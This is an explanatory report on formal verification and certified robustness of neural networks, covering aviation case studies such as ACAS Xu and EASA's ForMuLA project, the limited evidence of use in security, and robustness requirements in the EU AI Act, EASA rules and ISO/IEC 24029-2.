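Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. These originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 verification competition allowed 116 seconds per check, or six hours for the full set. Ten of the 13 tools, including the winner, ran on a machine with 32 virtual processors and a 24-gigabyte graphics card. At $2 an hour, repeating all the checks after retraining would cost at most $12, although some might remain undecided.

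A collision avoidance system can give acceptable advice at each moment and still allow a collision, because the pilot may react late or the advice may change during a turn. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) therefore combined bounds on the network's outputs with a calculation of every way an encounter could develop. Some systems passed, and when looser assumptions about the aircraft's movements made a collision possible, the researchers could restore the guarantee by changing the system, for example by lowering the penalty for issuing an alert. The paper describes the verified systems as notional, so it shows that such proofs are feasible but not that any airline or drone operator relies on them.

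Engineers can also keep a faulty network and guard against its known errors. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) presents safety nets as a way to certify neural networks. Since the ACAS Xu networks approximate a table, a simple safety net could list the situations where they are wrong and use the table's answer there.

### Predicting the life of a bearing

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, published a joint report on formal methods in April 2023. Their project, ForMuLA, studied the use of these methods in "learning assurance", the evidence that a trained model and its development process are sound enough for aviation. The test case was a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings from sensor readings. According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, maintenance staff on the ground would use the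 estimates, so a wrong one would not directly affect an aircraft in flight.

Collins also contributed three convolutional networks for this task to the verification competition, along with three kinds of property:

- Robustness: the estimate must stay within set limits when between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- Monotonicity: the estimate must move in the expected direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%. For example, stronger vibration should not lengthen a bearing's predicted life.
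- If-then rules: when the readings lie in certain ranges, the estimate must lie in a range that engineers expect.

The if-then rules matter because a network that predicted 500 hours for every bearing would be perfectly robust, and its estimate would never move in the wrong direction, but it would fail any rule that required different estimates for new and worn bearings. All of these checks are run on the finished network before release.

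EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need further development before they scale to larger models. It recommended no particular method. Collins had a commercial interest in a positive result, and Cofer's (2023) slides on the project list "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area" among its goals. EASA's reservation about scale is therefore probably more informative than its positive conclusion.

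Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) worked on a related maintenance problem at Airbus, using a network that predicts the stress on an aircraft part from the loads on it. They tested whether small input errors could change the prediction too much, and saved time by running several verification methods in sequence.

EASA continued this work in the MLEAP project, with Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the verification company Numalis. EASA lists three use cases: drone collision avoidance with ACAS Xu, speech recognition for air traffic control, and maintenance inspection using pictures. The last two take much larger inputs than the five numbers ACAS Xu uses, so they are a harder test of whether the methods scale. The final report also covers whether training data are representative and whether a model will perform well on new data, which EASA treats as separate questions from robustness.

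### Little evidence from security

The competition report, the EASA publications and the position paper by Mangal and colleagues don't identify any malware or network-intrusion detector that certifies production traffic, or any company that says it runs certificates on live predictions. This is limited evidence, because none of these documents set out to survey the security industry, and security companies often keep their defences secret.

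The competition includes a benchmark called malbeware, which appears to concern malware, but the organisers had not received a description of it when they published the results. Another benchmark, closer to a live security filter, consists of two sentence classifiers, each with one hidden layer of 128 neurons. One is meant to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and the other concerns medical questions. Their proposers describe screening text before it reaches a larger language model as a possible use of verified classifiers, not an existing one.

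A rough calculation shows why certifying network traffic would be difficult. Suppose a detector classifies 10,000 connections per second. Voráček's betting method for randomized smoothing took 0.05 to 0.17 seconds per small picture, so at that speed the operator would need 500 to 1,700 graphics cards. A Lipschitz certificate would take far less computation, but the certifier could still abstain. If it abstained on 1% of connections, 100 per second would need a fallback. If that fallback were human review at five seconds per connection, 500 reviewers would have to be working at all times.

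The usual certificates are also a poor match for malware. An attacker can often add unused data to a program without affecting what it does, and may change thousands of values this way. A useful certificate would have to cover the edits that leave the program working, and a small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ range does not describe those edits.

### Why companies might not use certificates

Mangal and colleagues wrote in 2023 that certified defences "are not widely adopted", although practitioners were deploying models that remained open to adversarial examples. They cite no survey for this, so it is an informed judgement. The aviation projects were trials and research studies, so they don't contradict it.

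The same paper offers some possible reasons. A model is usually one part of a larger system, and it is often unclear how much a more robust model would make the whole system safer. Critics also object that some real attackers can exceed the certified radius, while many others cannot control every pixel. Mangal and colleagues still defend certification, partly because they consider resistance to small changes a minimum requirement for security-critical uses.

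The competition benchmarks also suggest that verifiers often cannot handle a system in the form people use. One benchmark concerns learned database indexes, which predict where a record is stored. The original design arranges several networks in a tree, and the first network's output determines which one runs next. Verifiers had trouble with this selection step, so the proposers trained a single larger network instead. An object detection benchmark replaces the main part of the YOLOv2 model with a much smaller network that takes 52-by-52-pixel images. A company with a working product would have to redesign it in a similar way or wait for better tools.

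Surveys or interviews with practitioners would be the best way to find out which of these obstacles matters most and whether adoption has grown since 2023. The low adoption that Mangal and colleagues describe seems likely to persist, but nobody can put a reliable figure on it without such evidence from 2025 or 2026. The accuracy losses and abstention rates measured in experiments would discourage many companies even if certification took no computing time.

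### What the official texts require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers robustness in many high-risk systems, while EASA is preparing separate rules for aviation. The standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to apply formal methods to neural networks.

| Text | Status | Kind of evidence | When it is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 15 of the AI Act | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Left open, with no mention of formal proof | Before the system goes on the market, then kept up to date |
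| EASA concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance published in March 2024 | Formal methods are one option | During development and verification |
| EASA's 2025 rule proposal | Proposal | No requirement for formal proof in EASA's announcement | Before approval for use in aviation |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Voluntary standard published in 2023 | Formal methods | At several stages, from design to operation |

*Article 15* of the law, as published by the European Commission, requires "an appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Providers may achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, so handing difficult cases to a person could count towards robustness. The paragraph on cybersecurity calls for measures against adversarial examples and poisoning "where appropriate". A certificate could help a provider show compliance with this paragraph, but so could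 attack tests, input filters or monitoring.

Article 15 requires providers to state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but does not require them to state its certified accuracy or any other robustness figure. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), identify shortcomings in these provisions and aim to help standards bodies connect the legal terms to machine learning research. The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which could eventually make the term "appropriate" more specific.

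The requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

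The same regulation narrows the range of systems that count as safety components. A classifier that inspects factory parts only for non-safety aspects of quality would not count unless its failure could endanger someone's health or safety, for example by letting a cracked brake part through.

Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts aviation rules. The regulation treats industrial machinery similarly, and the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

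The latest published guidance in aviation is Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, dated 6 March 2024 according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. Issue 3 is planned. Ducoffe and Povéda say that, in an earlier issue, EASA advocated formal methods both when developers manage the training process and when they verify the inference model, the version that will run on the aircraft's computer. The second check matters because converting the network for new hardware can change how it rounds numbers.

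EASA's proposal for binding rules, NPA 2025-07, contains what EASA calls detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness. Unmanned Airspace reported that the public had three months to comment and that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards domain-specific requirements by September 2026. A separate industry standard in preparation, ED-324/ARP6983, uses "stability" to mean local robustness.

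ISO/IEC 24029-2 is the only one of these texts that focuses on formal proof. It describes how to choose, apply and manage formal methods during design, validation, deployment and monitoring. A company that follows it would need more than attack tests, but the standard is voluntary. A customer could make it binding by contract, but would also have to specify which properties the supplier must prove, over what input ranges and for what share of cases.
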